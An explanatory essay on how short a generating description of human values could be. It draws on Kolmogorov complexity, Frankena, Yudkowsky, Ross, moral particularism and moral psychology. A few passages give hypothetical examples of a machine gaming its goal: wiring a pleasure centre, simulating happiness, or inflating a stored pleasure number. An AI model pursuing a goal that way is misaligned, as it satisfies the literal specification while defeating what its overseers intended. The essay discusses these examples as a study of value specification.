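# How simple a generating description of human values can be

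## What a generating description of human values is

A generating description of human values explains what produces the things people care about, rather than listing those things. People have long asked how short such an account could be. Eudoxus and Epicurus held that pleasure was the only thing good in itself, while Plato argued in the *Philebus* that a good life mixes pleasure with other goods, including wisdom and proportion. Psychologists later asked a related question, about what leads people to judge as they do, and some AI researchers now ask how much information a machine would need before it could act on human values.

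In *Ethics* (1973), the American philosopher William Frankena listed things people might want for their own sakes rather than for what they lead to. His list, now a standard example in the argument, includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, contentment, knowledge, wisdom, beauty, the experience of art, virtue, love, friendship, a fair division of good and bad fortune, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* counts it among the most comprehensive lists of its kind.

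In *Complexity of value*, an article on the web forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces these items as things that many cultures and people seem to value. Frankena's claim was narrower. He collected the candidates that philosophers consider when they ask what it is rational to desire for its own sake, without surveying any cultures, and he noted that the items overlap and that the list could be extended. He gave religious experiences no separate entry because they presuppose the existence of God, a question he wanted to leave aside. It therefore matters little that the list has exactly eighteen entries. The more important question is whether the entries are separate facts about human beings or all follow from something shorter.

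### Catalogue and generator

Philosophers have long tried to shorten such lists. G. E. Moore emphasised certain pleasures, beauty, aesthetic experience, knowledge and personal affection. Henry Sidgwick kept only pleasure. Frankena himself reduced the list to two factors. He thought that whatever is good on it is good because it contains satisfaction or some kind of excellence, and that nothing is good in itself unless somebody finds it satisfying in some way.

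Reducing the list from eighteen lines to the two words "excellence" and "satisfaction" shortens the description less than it seems to, because a good part of the list is still needed but no longer stated. Frankena uses "excellence" to mean excellence by a standard that suits the activity, such as beauty in art, truth in inquiry, bodily skill in athletics and rightness in moral conduct. The word doesn't specify those standards, and a reader would need them to work out what to admire in a sonnet or a high jump. "Satisfaction" has a milder form of the same problem, since Frankena thinks that contentment and beatitude, for instance, differ in kind and have no common measure.

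A catalogue, then, states values one by one. A generator is whatever yields them when it has suitable inputs: a principle from which they follow, say, or a set of drives, or a capacity for learning them. The test is whether somebody who had the generator and its inputs, but had never seen the catalogue, could arrive at the catalogue. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value*, an older page than Yudkowsky's article, offers a small case where this works. The desire to survive leads to innumerable actions and subgoals, so that someone who knew only that people want to live could predict granaries, door locks and vaccination without a separate entry for each. (The same page denies that this one desire covers all of human life. It would be hard to get string quartets out of it.)

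Chess shows how much longer a catalogue can be than its generator. The rules fit on a page, and they determine whether perfect play from any legal position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, because one can in principle work backwards from finished games. Yet the literature on openings and endings fills libraries. Deriving that literature from the rules would take a great deal of computation. *Conceptual and Computational Intractability*, a study of Kolmogorov complexity in human psychology, recounts that when researchers in the 1950s turned ideas about chess thinking into working models, they found that beating a human player required enormous computing resources, especially time. A reader who had the literature but not the rules might well think chess was a collection of unrelated maxims about rooks, open files and premature queen moves.

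In an interview published by Web of Stories, the speaker points out that people often cannot tell whether something that looks complicated has many laws or was produced by a simple program through a huge computation. The speaker's example is the energy levels of atomic nuclei, which seem to need a great many rules, but which physicists believe follow from two theories, quantum chromodynamics and quantum electrodynamics. Human values could likewise follow from a few rules, or they could be like a telephone directory, where no entry can be derived from the others.

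Some facts in a chess library depend on the players and their history rather than on the rules, such as the name of the Sicilian Defence or Capablanca's loss of his title in 1927. A generator of good play doesn't need to produce these facts. But someone has to decide beforehand which parts of the library it should produce, and someone has to make the same decision for human values.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

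The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to state that thing in a given language. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, begins with English and counts syllables instead of bits. A larger number can have a shorter description. Ten billion is "ten to the ten", which takes four syllables. The much smaller number 637,291,037 has no such shortcut, and reading out its digits in a sentence takes eighteen.

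If a programming language replaces English, and bits replace syllables, the result is Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced independently between 1964 and 1966. Let U be a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and let ℓ(p) be the length of a program p in bits. Then the complexity of a string of symbols x is

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

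or, in words, the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The figure depends somewhat on the choice of language, and it takes no account of how long the program runs. Bédard stresses that the measure applies to an individual object as it stands, with no need to suppose that the object came from some population with known probabilities. That is convenient for human values, since nobody has a population of other humanities to compare them with.

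A thousand digits of pi and a thousand rolls of a fair ten-sided die are hard to tell apart by eye, and each sequence takes about 3,300 bits to write out, because a decimal digit carries roughly 3.3 bits. But a program of a couple of hundred characters, perhaps 1,600 bits, can compute the digits of pi. With one number changed, the same program prints a million digits, which would take 3.3 million bits to write out. There is almost certainly no comparably short program for the die rolls. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains that, for random strings in general, the shortest program amounts to the instruction "print" followed by the string itself.

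There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n bits. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits, and the digits of pi are among these few.

Even if human values look irregular, that is weak evidence that they have no short description, since the digits of pi also look irregular and a short program can generate them. Finding a short program that generates human values would show that their complexity is low, but failing to find one shows much less, because no general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity.

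### What the description has to reproduce

Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is defined for a particular string x, so applying it to human values requires first deciding what x encodes. It could encode people's behaviour, their moral judgments, or the values they would endorse after reflection. People who disagree about how simple human values are sometimes have different choices of x in mind.

Suppose a man sends fifty pounds to an appeal that shows one child's photograph, and throws away an appeal on behalf of ten thousand children. The next day, he judges that the ten thousand had the stronger claim. If he thinks about it for longer, he may settle on the principle that numbers count, or he may decide that a vivid connection with one person is a good reason for giving. A description of his behaviour has to include the photograph's influence, along with habit, fatigue and whatever else affected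 him that evening. A description of his judgments can leave out most of this but must reproduce his answer. A description of his reflective values, the ones he would hold after longer thought, can omit the photograph's influence if he would reject it. These three descriptions need not be similar in length.

The endpoint of such thinking is usually called reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they agree. The method, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, begins with considered judgments, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that fit these judgments and also explain and extend them. Where a principle and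 a judgment conflict, the person revises or gives up one of them. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the person makes only minor corrections to the initial judgments. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, any judgment is open to revision, and the person considers every principle that might plausibly fit, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics.

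The principles in this procedure are already something like a generating description. The encyclopedia entry treats judgments as expressions of a person's moral outlook and principles as candidate representations of it. An important difference from the nuclei, whose energy levels don't change to fit a physicist's theory, is that a person who finds a principle attractive enough can revise the judgments that conflict with it, so the target may move towards the description. Nobody has seen the whole target either, since Rawls himself doubted that anyone could ever complete the wide version. Claims about what people would value after completing it rest on much less reflection than it requires.

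A generating description could cover all human values or only the moral ones. Frankena applies moral goodness and badness only to persons, groups, and elements of personality such as motives and traits of character. Paintings, pleasure, knowledge and democratic government, if they are good, are good in other ways. Most of his list is therefore nonmoral, with virtue as the clearest exception. He also thinks that the experience of enjoying a sharp cheese is good in itself, and even a successful theory of moral judgment will not account for that value. So a very short account of morality could be correct even if the full catalogue of human values was long. The LessWrong wiki raises roughly this possibility, that only some values are morally relevant and that these form a manageable subset.

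### The generator and its inputs

A generator needs a body that can be hungry or hurt, an upbringing, and a culture with customs to pick up before it can produce human values. The same readiness to learn disgust from adults' faces may leave a child unable to eat pork in one place and horse in another. Calling a generating description "short" can therefore mean two very different things: that the generator alone is short, or that the generator and everything it takes in are short together.

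The notation makes the gap plain. Write g for the generator, i for the inputs and v for the resulting values. A program that contains both g and i can output v, so

$$K(v) \le K(g) + K(i) + c$$

where c is a small constant for joining the parts. If i is a lifetime of experience, K(i) may be enormous, and then the inequality puts no useful limit on K(v), however small g is. What a short generator does keep small is the conditional complexity K(v | i), the length of the shortest program that outputs v when the machine receives i free of charge. Someone who holds that a few drives produce all human values is usually making a claim of this conditional kind.

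A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post about whether machines could infer human values from examples, argues that even if the reward functions in the brain stem are fairly simple, the values a brain acquires under them could need a longer description, because the brain also learns from a long and very particular stream of data.

The question becomes trivial at either extreme in the choice of inputs. "Value whatever the people around you value" is about as short as a generator can get, and with the right inputs it would reproduce much of any culture's catalogue. But it would explain very little, since all the content comes from outside and the origin of those people's values is left unexplained. At the other extreme, the same commenter concedes that with unlimited computing power even the inputs would need only a few bits, because simple physical laws ultimately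 produced them. Some bits would presumably also be needed to pick out the Earth. By that measure almost everything is simple, including values. An informative answer has to lie between these extremes and specify which inputs it takes for granted.

Moral differences between societies do not count against a short generator, because the same drives or capacities could produce different values from different upbringings. But if the description's length also includes the generator's inputs, such as upbringing, each local peculiarity that the generator does not predict makes the description longer.

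### Five families of answer

Yudkowsky and others hold that the catalogue has no short source, because what people value involves a large number of independent facts. This view is called "complexity of value". Some moral psychologists trace moral judgments to a short list of concerns, which may be harm alone, several concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, or different kinds of cooperation. Others look for a short procedure that computes the judgments, either unconscious rules, similar to a grammar, that apply to the causes and intentions behind an act, or a simulated bargain over what the people affected would agree to. Another family of theories derives morality from broader social abilities, such as working out what others think and want, learning and enforcing the local rules, and arguing about those rules with other people. The remaining family starts with a few innate drives and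 leaves the rest to a lifetime of learning. One example is the shard theory of Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). According to that summary, seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward centre, and learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke, until friendship itself influences the person's decisions.

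## The view that values do not compress

Yudkowsky argues for the complexity of value by imagining a programmer who must write down everything a very capable machine should aim for. Once finished, the machine cannot learn anything more from humans. Yudkowsky holds that if those aims took only a small amount of data or code to state, the machine would not do acceptably right things. In his view, Frankena's list would not fit into one page of Python.

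The ban on learning from people makes the thesis much narrower. In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky says he means to exclude "meta" solutions, such as a machine that learns values from labelled examples and asks about the ambiguities. So a short program that learned human values by observing humans would not refute him. He also excludes short programs that need absurd amounts of computation, such as one that re-runs evolution. In the notation for generators and inputs, he claims that K(v) is large but makes no claim about K(v | i). Somebody could accept the thesis and still believe that a few drives, given a lifetime of experience, produce everything a person values.

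He divides the thesis into three claims. Intrinsic complexity means that people's values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Incompressibility means that attempts to reduce them to one elegant principle fail. Fragility means that a description missing a small part can lead to an outcome with almost none of the value. One of these claims can be true without another. For example, a telephone number is short but fragile, since a caller who gets one digit wrong reaches a stranger, while a long novel stays readable with every twentieth letter missing.

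### Worthwhile happiness

Yudkowsky supports intrinsic complexity with an imagined conversation, which he calls a very bad example that may still convey the right intuition. A programmer wants a machine to bring about worthwhile happiness. The machine proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. The programmer explains the problem and supplies labelled examples, and the machine proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it proposes a human being in a perfect simulation. The programmer then says that beliefs should be true and that friends should be real people rather than hallucinations, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each time, the machine needs a fact it could not work out from the earlier answers. Yudkowsky thinks the programmer's task is at least as hard as writing by hand a rule that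 recognises cats in pictures, which computers now do by learning from examples.

However, several corrections in such a conversation can stem from one missing fact. The wire, the simulation and the hallucinated friends arguably all fail because the person only seems to be doing and knowing things. A machine that had this fact at the start could have rejected all three, but it would still have needed to learn what makes a friendship good. So the conversation makes it plausible that "happiness" alone is too short a specification, but it doesn't show how many parts the full one has.

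Yudkowsky thinks reasoning about questions of fact has a short core. An ideal reasoner needs little more than a preference for simpler hypotheses (Occam's razor) and a rule for shifting confidence towards hypotheses that fit the evidence (Bayesian updating). Natural selection favoured ancestors who could find fruit trees, avoid poisonous snakes and notice plots against them. In developing these skills, they acquired enough of the core for their descendants to work out how the planets move and, eventually, general relativity. He expects no such core for values. A machine that behaves well in situations A, B and C may do the wrong thing in situation D, because D may involve something valuable that was absent from the others.

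People seem to extend their moral views to new situations quite easily, but this is weak evidence that human values have a simple core. Almost everyone can see, without being taught it, that a surgeon may not take an unconscious patient's spare kidney. The people who agree about this already have human values, and they would agree just as readily whether those values consisted of a thousand facts or one short rule.

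### One criterion, many desires

Evolution may explain how people came to have a long list of values. Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of a gene that its bearers and their relatives pass on. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why such a simple criterion did not produce creatures who cared only about fitness. Such creatures would eat because they had concluded that reproduction required it, and they would never use contraception to enjoy sex without children. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, but any grandmother who became a net drain on resources would kill herself.

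Yudkowsky answers that evolution had to build on what was already there. For millions of years, animals had brains that could learn from rewards but could not reason about distant consequences. No such animal could foresee that eating sugary food in autumn would let it store fat, survive the winter and mate in spring. Selection instead favoured animals that found sugar rewarding in itself and so only had to learn where to get it. Other rewards evolved for building nests, driving off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances, discovering important truths, arguing persuasively and having sex.

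When hominids later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. Rebuilding their whole motivational system around a concept of fitness would have been a far bigger change, and nobody had that concept before the twentieth century. In Yudkowsky's words, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." People now pursue chocolate, sex with birth control and the music of Bach whether or not these help them reproduce.

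This is a good answer to anyone who expects human values to be simple because the process that shaped them had a simple criterion, but it is a poor guide to how long the description has to be. "A thousand" is a figure of speech, and the essay names fewer than twenty desires. A psychologist who derives values from a few innate drives could accept nearly the whole story. The story also implies an upper limit, since whatever people inherit has to fit into the genome, whose roughly three billion letters take up about 750 megabytes. Presumably most of those letters have little to do with what people want.

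Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and concentrate on kindness. They suggest that early hominids needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was for each brain to use itself as a model of the others. They think this model was poorly separated from the hominid's own feelings, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. On this account, friendship evolved from the need for allies and romantic love from patterns of mating, and in humans both blended with family love into a general goodwill. Aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved a more exact form of concern, with one degree for a relative who shares 50 per cent of their origins and another for one who shares 12.5 per cent.

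Accidents of culture then shaped human values further. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the Christian belief that God made all human beings played a real part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that every path humanity could have taken would have led to universal moral concern. They offer their account of empathy as a decent guess and admit that it is oversimplified. Their claim about slavery is even harder to check, because we can't rerun history.

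Even if they are right on both counts, values can be accidental without being complex. Which side of the road a country drives on is an accident of history, and it takes one bit to record. The story about empathy actually favours a fairly short generator, since a single shortcut, using one's own brain to simulate other people's, would account for wincing, sympathy and perhaps part of friendship. Accidents lengthen the description mainly for someone who, like Yudkowsky's programmer, has neither a human brain nor human history to start from. A psychologist explaining human beings can take the brain for granted.

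### Testing a reduction

People often try to shorten Frankena's list by claiming that we want one thing on it only because it leads to another. Yudkowsky proposes a test for such claims, using freedom and happiness as his example. A little more freedom often makes a person happier, so an agent who cared only about happiness and could change the world only slightly might well promote freedom. But freedom is only one way of producing happiness, and some of the others are probably better. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful agent with no other aim would create a large number of brains and set them all to maximum happiness. Anybody who thinks something is missing from that world cares about something besides happiness.

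Yudkowsky considers Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all human value to pleasure a failure, and a world of brains wired up for pleasure does seem to count against it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross had already rejected hedonism without any such thought experiment in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He found it clear on reflection that people think a good character, or an intelligent understanding of the world, is at least as good in itself as pleasure.

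A hedonist can reply that people have good hedonistic reasons to think this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), utilitarians commonly distinguish the standard that makes acts right from the guides people should follow day to day. "Buy low and sell high" defines success in the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. Liberty, honesty and real friends have produced pleasure so reliably that people do well to value them without checking the results each time. On this view, someone who recoils from the wired-up brains is relying on a sound guide in conditions where it no longer works.

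This reply requires the hedonist to treat a very common judgment as a mistake, and so to give up on describing the judgments people actually make. The hedonist can still make a claim about the judgments people would make after correcting themselves, but some people would surely still object to the wired-up brains after they had fully understood the reply.

Hedonists have a better reply if they claim only that pleasure generates human values. A miser may have come to love money because of what it could buy, and may now refuse to spend any. A history of rewards explains this love, even though money is no longer a means to anything else for the miser. Pleasure could have produced people's attachment to freedom in the same way. Yudkowsky's test shows whether somebody would now give up freedom for more happiness, but not how they came to care about freedom. It also compares one item on the list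 with another, so it cannot rule out that both come from something that isn't on the list.

A full description of hedonism would be longer than "maximise pleasure". It would have to specify which physical processes count as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and whether to aim for the highest total or the highest average. A machine told to maximise pleasure could simply store a bigger number if it measured pleasure by a number in a computer's memory. Nobody has written a full description, though it might still be much shorter than a full account of everything on Frankena's list.

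### The counting argument

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt any reduction before examining it, which is that most strings have no short description. He says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, and he thinks one should strongly expect that a specification of human values has no short description either.

That figure fits a saving of ten bits. Each further bit saved halves the share of strings that qualify, and ten bytes are eighty bits, so the share is at most about

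$$\frac{2^{7920}}{2^{8000}} = 2^{-80}$$

or one in 1.2 × 10²⁴. For a description of ten bytes, the share falls to about one in 2⁷⁹²⁰, a number with 2,385 digits. The correction makes Yudkowsky's argument stronger, if anything.

The calculation wrongly treats all strings as equally likely, as if the specification came from 8,000 coin tosses. Few things of interest are produced that way. English prose, photographs and tide tables all compress well. By the calculation's reasoning, an astronomer before Newton should have been almost certain that no short law lay behind a long table of planetary positions.

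It is also unclear which 1,000 bytes the argument is about. If they are the shortest possible specification of human values, they are incompressible by definition, and the counting adds no further support. If they are a specification somebody has managed to write, such as a tidied-up version of Frankena's list, they may well contain a lot of redundancy, and comparing them to coin tosses is a bad way to estimate how much.

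Some defenders of the thesis argue, without counting strings, that only a few of the goals an agent could have are simple, and that an agent would have one of those only if something had built it cleanly around that goal. Human brains, they say, are full of accidental complications, and expecting these to produce a simple aim would be like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. On this view, one should assume that human values are complex unless there is special evidence that they are simple.

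Critics question the assumption that simplicity is rare. Many things in mathematics are simple, and the dispute is over whether values are more like those or more like something complex, such as the air in a room. Critics also argue that much of the brain's complexity has nothing to do with values. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may shout obscenities without valuing obscenity, and people are unlikely to value their exact susceptibility to gambling addiction. Defenders of the view that values do not compress therefore need a further argument that a substantial part of the complexity belongs to the values, and that people would keep it on reflection.

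The critics have the stronger argument about a generating description. An explanation of why people value what they do is a factual hypothesis, and simpler factual hypotheses deserve some preference. This preference doesn't extend to claims about what people ought to value, since Occam's razor gives no reason to want fewer things. The evolutionary argument is better evidence for complexity than the counting argument, because it at least concerns how brains came to be the way they are.

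### Duties without a master principle

Philosophers argued against a single moral principle long before Yudkowsky did. Ross mainly opposed a view he found in Moore, that an act is right if it produces more good than any alternative. Suppose a woman could do equal amounts of good by keeping a promise or by helping someone she had promised nothing. On Moore's view, she has no reason to prefer one to the other. Ross had no doubt that she should keep the promise. He agreed that she should break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident, but thought this was because relieving distress was then the more pressing duty. People who keep a promise are usually thinking about having made it, not about the total consequences.

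Ross called considerations like these prima facie duties, meaning features of an act, such as keeping a promise, that would make the act a duty if nothing else morally significant were involved. His list, which he did not claim was complete, includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He saw no reason to expect all duties to have the same basis, and he valued loyalty to the facts above "a hastily reached simplicity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) contrasts him with Sidgwick, who wanted moral theory to systematise and correct common opinion.

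Ross himself did a fair amount of compressing. According to the encyclopedia entry, his work contains only five basic duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, beneficence and non-maleficence), and he explains others through these. In his view, lying is wrong because it injures the person who hears the lie, and because people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to say what they really think. The duty to obey the law comes from gratitude for its benefits, an implicit promise to obey it, and the general good it does.

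Ross's list of five duties is short, but he gave no general rule for deciding which duty prevails when two conflict, beyond remarks such as that not harming people usually matters more than helping them. He thought a person could only study the situation and form a considered opinion. If such opinions follow a simple pattern, adding that pattern to Ross's list would give a short generating description of values, but if every conflict needs its own verdict, the verdicts would contain most of the information.

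McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no set of rules could replace moral judgments about particular cases. His example is kindness. A kind person is sensitive to other people's feelings, but must also be able to tell when somebody's rights matter more. McDowell finds it quite implausible that a person with any reasonably adult moral outlook makes such judgments by deducing them from general principles and the facts of the case. However subtle the rules were, whoever wrote them would meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong, and not necessarily because they had changed their mind.

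McDowell rejects the common feeling that a consistent outlook must have some rule behind it. He calls it a prejudice and argues against it with an example from Wittgenstein. Someone who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and does not admit to any mistake. Everything the person wrote up to 1,000 was compatible with continuing that way. So even for a rule as plain as adding 2, past behaviour does not prove that an inner mechanism will keep producing the right answers. McDowell thinks that if people can rely on one another to go on adding 2 without such proof, they need not demand a formula in ethics.

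Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, doubts even Ross's list. Particularists deny that morality is best understood in terms of principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy holds that the same consideration can be a reason for an act in one case, a reason against it in another, and no reason in a third. For example, the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it if the audience is receptive, and a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre, but it may be no reason if the remark has an offensive edge.

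According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the main motivation for particularism is that moral principles commonly have exceptions, which often have exceptions of their own. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who oppose particularism, give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right. Later, the person learns that many more people died as a result.

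However, a rule can include its exceptions. Opponents of particularism point out that there may be only finitely many considerations that can count as reasons, and finitely many conditions that strengthen, weaken or cancel them in regular ways. Dancy answers that if reasons behave as he describes, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents". That may be a fair objection to principles meant to explain why acts are right, but an accidental regularity can shorten a description of values as well as any other regularity.

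McDowell's kind person is also like a speaker of a language. Speakers can often see that a sentence is ungrammatical, though most could not state the rule it breaks. McDowell is concerned with principles that people could formulate and apply, whereas the programs that define Kolmogorov complexity need not use moral vocabulary or make sense to any reader. So a fairly short program could generate a moral outlook that nobody could write down as a code of conduct.

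### A finite pattern or a short one

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern in the acts that people call right or wrong, because people can learn these words. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. The best explanation, they argue, is that the examples have something in common that the learners have picked up. Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises this argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

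What they have in common may be a disjunction, meaning a list of alternatives. Suppose there are only four games. Chess and draughts share one feature, draughts and tennis share another, and tennis and football share a third. No feature belongs to all four, but each game has at least one of the three, so somebody who had learned the list could recognise a game. The three philosophers allow that the pattern may be enormously complex, so their argument supports a finite pattern but does not establish how long it is.

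Another philosopher, Jay Garfield, objects that people have limited minds, so any pattern they could learn would have to be short and clear. Tsu adds that it is then puzzling that nobody has convincingly stated one, even for the word "game". But the example of grammar suggests that people can learn much more than they can state.

A rough calculation indicates how long a learnable pattern could be. A child who hears a hundred verdicts of "right" or "wrong" every day for fifteen years hears 547,500 in total. Each carries at most one bit, so together they supply at most about 68 kilobytes of information. That is nearly seventy times the size of Yudkowsky's 1,000-byte specification, not counting what the child was born with or learns from stories and explanations.

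People learn from examples how to judge new moral cases, so each case can't be an independent fact. Yudkowsky's view doesn't require that each one is. A thousand independent facts that each bear on many cases would be learnable, and together they would still be far more complex than one simple rule.

Tsu thinks people may not need a common pattern to use a concept competently. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds, which suggests that they rely on features of typical examples. The philosopher John Horty explains competence with a concept by default assumptions. For example, people assume that a bird flies until they learn that it is a penguin. Alternatively, competent speakers may share a way of life rather than knowledge of a common feature. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes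 and dances for his aged parents, which a Chinese observer would recognise as filial piety but a foreigner might not.

The question of length depends little on which of these accounts is correct. A set of typical examples with a measure of similarity is a description, and so is a list of defaults with their exceptions. Even a class of things with no interesting feature in common can have a short description. The word "jade", another of Tsu's examples, covers two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions, but "jadeite or nephrite" describes the class in three words.

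In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. He suspects that even a single encyclopaedia volume would be too long. Computers can manage much more, and he estimates that the 200 million lines of code in one version of the Debian operating system would fill about 1,000 volumes. There is a decent case both for the particularists' claim that no surveyable standard captures morality and for Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim that some finite standard does. Both claims could be true, and the standard's length could be anywhere from a few pages to a small library.

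### Fragile values and simple futures

How much it matters if a description leaves something out depends on how the values combine. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that has almost all human values but no dislike of repetition, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. In his article on complexity, he suggests that a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per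 cent of it.

People get bored and go on wanting new things for their own sake. Yudkowsky argues that most agents would not develop this taste for novelty, even though an agent that never tries anything new will miss better ways to reach its goals. He expects them to explore only as long as exploring helps, and then to repeat the best option they have found.

Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of twenty values. If its overall worth is the average of these scores, neglecting one value lowers that worth by at most 0.05. If its worth is their product, a zero on any one value makes the future worthless. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because consciousness does seem to multiply the worth of everything else, and variety may do so too. Many of the values on Frankena's list do not seem to work this way. A world in which nobody had adventures, or cared about a good name, would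 be poorer but not worthless. The thesis that value is fragile can therefore be true even if only a few values multiply the rest, and those few might not take long to describe.

The future that values lead to also depends on how they combine, and complex values can lead to a simple future. Suppose an alien has all the values of a typical human, plus a wish to fill the universe with matter in a state of constant bliss, which it cares about far more than anything else. As long as it cannot do this, it behaves much like its human neighbours. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent machine, the universe will become very uniform, even though the alien's values take longer to describe than a human's.

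Human beings might be a little like this alien. Someone with a galaxy's resources could easily satisfy most desires, since a person can eat only so many dinners. Suppose that nineteen values can contribute at most 100 units each, while a twentieth contributes one unit for every star that people put to use. If people use 100 billion stars, the twentieth value contributes 100 billion units and the other nineteen contribute at most 1,900 combined. A machine that pursued only the twentieth would need just a very short description to obtain almost all the available value.

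This shortcut works only if the values add up. If one of the nineteen values multiplies the others, as consciousness may, leaving it out would cancel all the value gained from the stars. A simple aim can also produce a complex future, just as the short rules of chess have produced a large literature on openings. And people do not know their own preferences well enough to say which of their desires, if any, would keep growing with the available resources.

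## Short lists of moral concerns: harm, moral foundations and kinds of cooperation

Ross reached his five basic duties by reflecting on what he and other thoughtful people believed. Psychologists who look for a similar list collect judgments from many people, and they want to explain those judgments rather than settle whether they are right. They disagree about how long the list is. *Moral Pluralism*, an online text on moral psychology, defines a monist as someone who bases every genuinely moral concern on one thing, most likely harm, and a pluralist as someone who recognises several concerns that do not reduce to one. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray are monists, although they accept that cultures differ in what they see as harmful. Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham count five or six concerns, and the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry counts seven.

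### Harm as the one concern

People who read the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" assume that the man did something wrong, although "gish" isn't a word. Schein and Gray think readers are reacting to the structure of the event, in which someone acts on purpose and someone vulnerable suffers as a result. They call their theory dyadic morality, after this pair of agent and victim. By "harm" they mean an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient, where a patient is anyone or anything that seems able to suffer. A falling rock that injures a walker does no harm in this sense.

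On their account, a person judges an act by comparing it with this template, much as people classify an animal by its resemblance to typical mammals. The act seems worse the more obvious the intention, the suffering and the causal link between them. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face fits the template almost perfectly, while a one-year-old who squashes an ant hardly fits it, since toddlers plan very little and ants don't seem to feel much. A less obvious causal link explains why people object less when a drug company raises the price of a life-saving medicine through an intermediary than when it does so directly.

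Schein and Gray think a moral judgment requires a broken norm and a bad feeling as well as harm. Giving a stranger a million pounds is very unusual, but nobody minds. A diner who spits in his own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other guests, but this doesn't seem immoral in the way that theft does. Schein and Gray say this is because there is no victim. So even a theory with a single concern needs the local norms as a separate input, which makes its generating description longer than the word "harm".

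### Wrongs without a victim

In an early statement of the theory, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argued that people understand all moral transgressions as an agent causing suffering, including breaches of purity that seem to hurt nobody. Haidt's best-known evidence against this view is an unpublished experiment in which he and two colleagues told participants about a brother and sister who secretly have loving, consensual sex. The researchers assured participants that no harm came of it, but they kept condemning the act after they had run out of reasons, a reaction the researchers called moral dumbfounding. Haidt concluded that the condemnation was not based on harm.

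Schein and Gray reply that the participants never believed the assurances. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked about this, people did not accept that the siblings' act would have no bad consequences. Schein and Gray also cite a 1993 study in which Haidt, Koller and Dias asked adults in Philadelphia and rural Brazil about consensual incest. In that study, 45 per cent called it wrong everywhere, 64 per cent thought it deserved punishment, and 59 per cent named somebody it would hurt. Schein and Gray take the similar percentages as support for their theory. However, the people who named a victim need not be the ones who wanted punishment. As few as 23 per cent of the sample could have done both, and at least 5 per cent must have wanted punishment without naming a victim.

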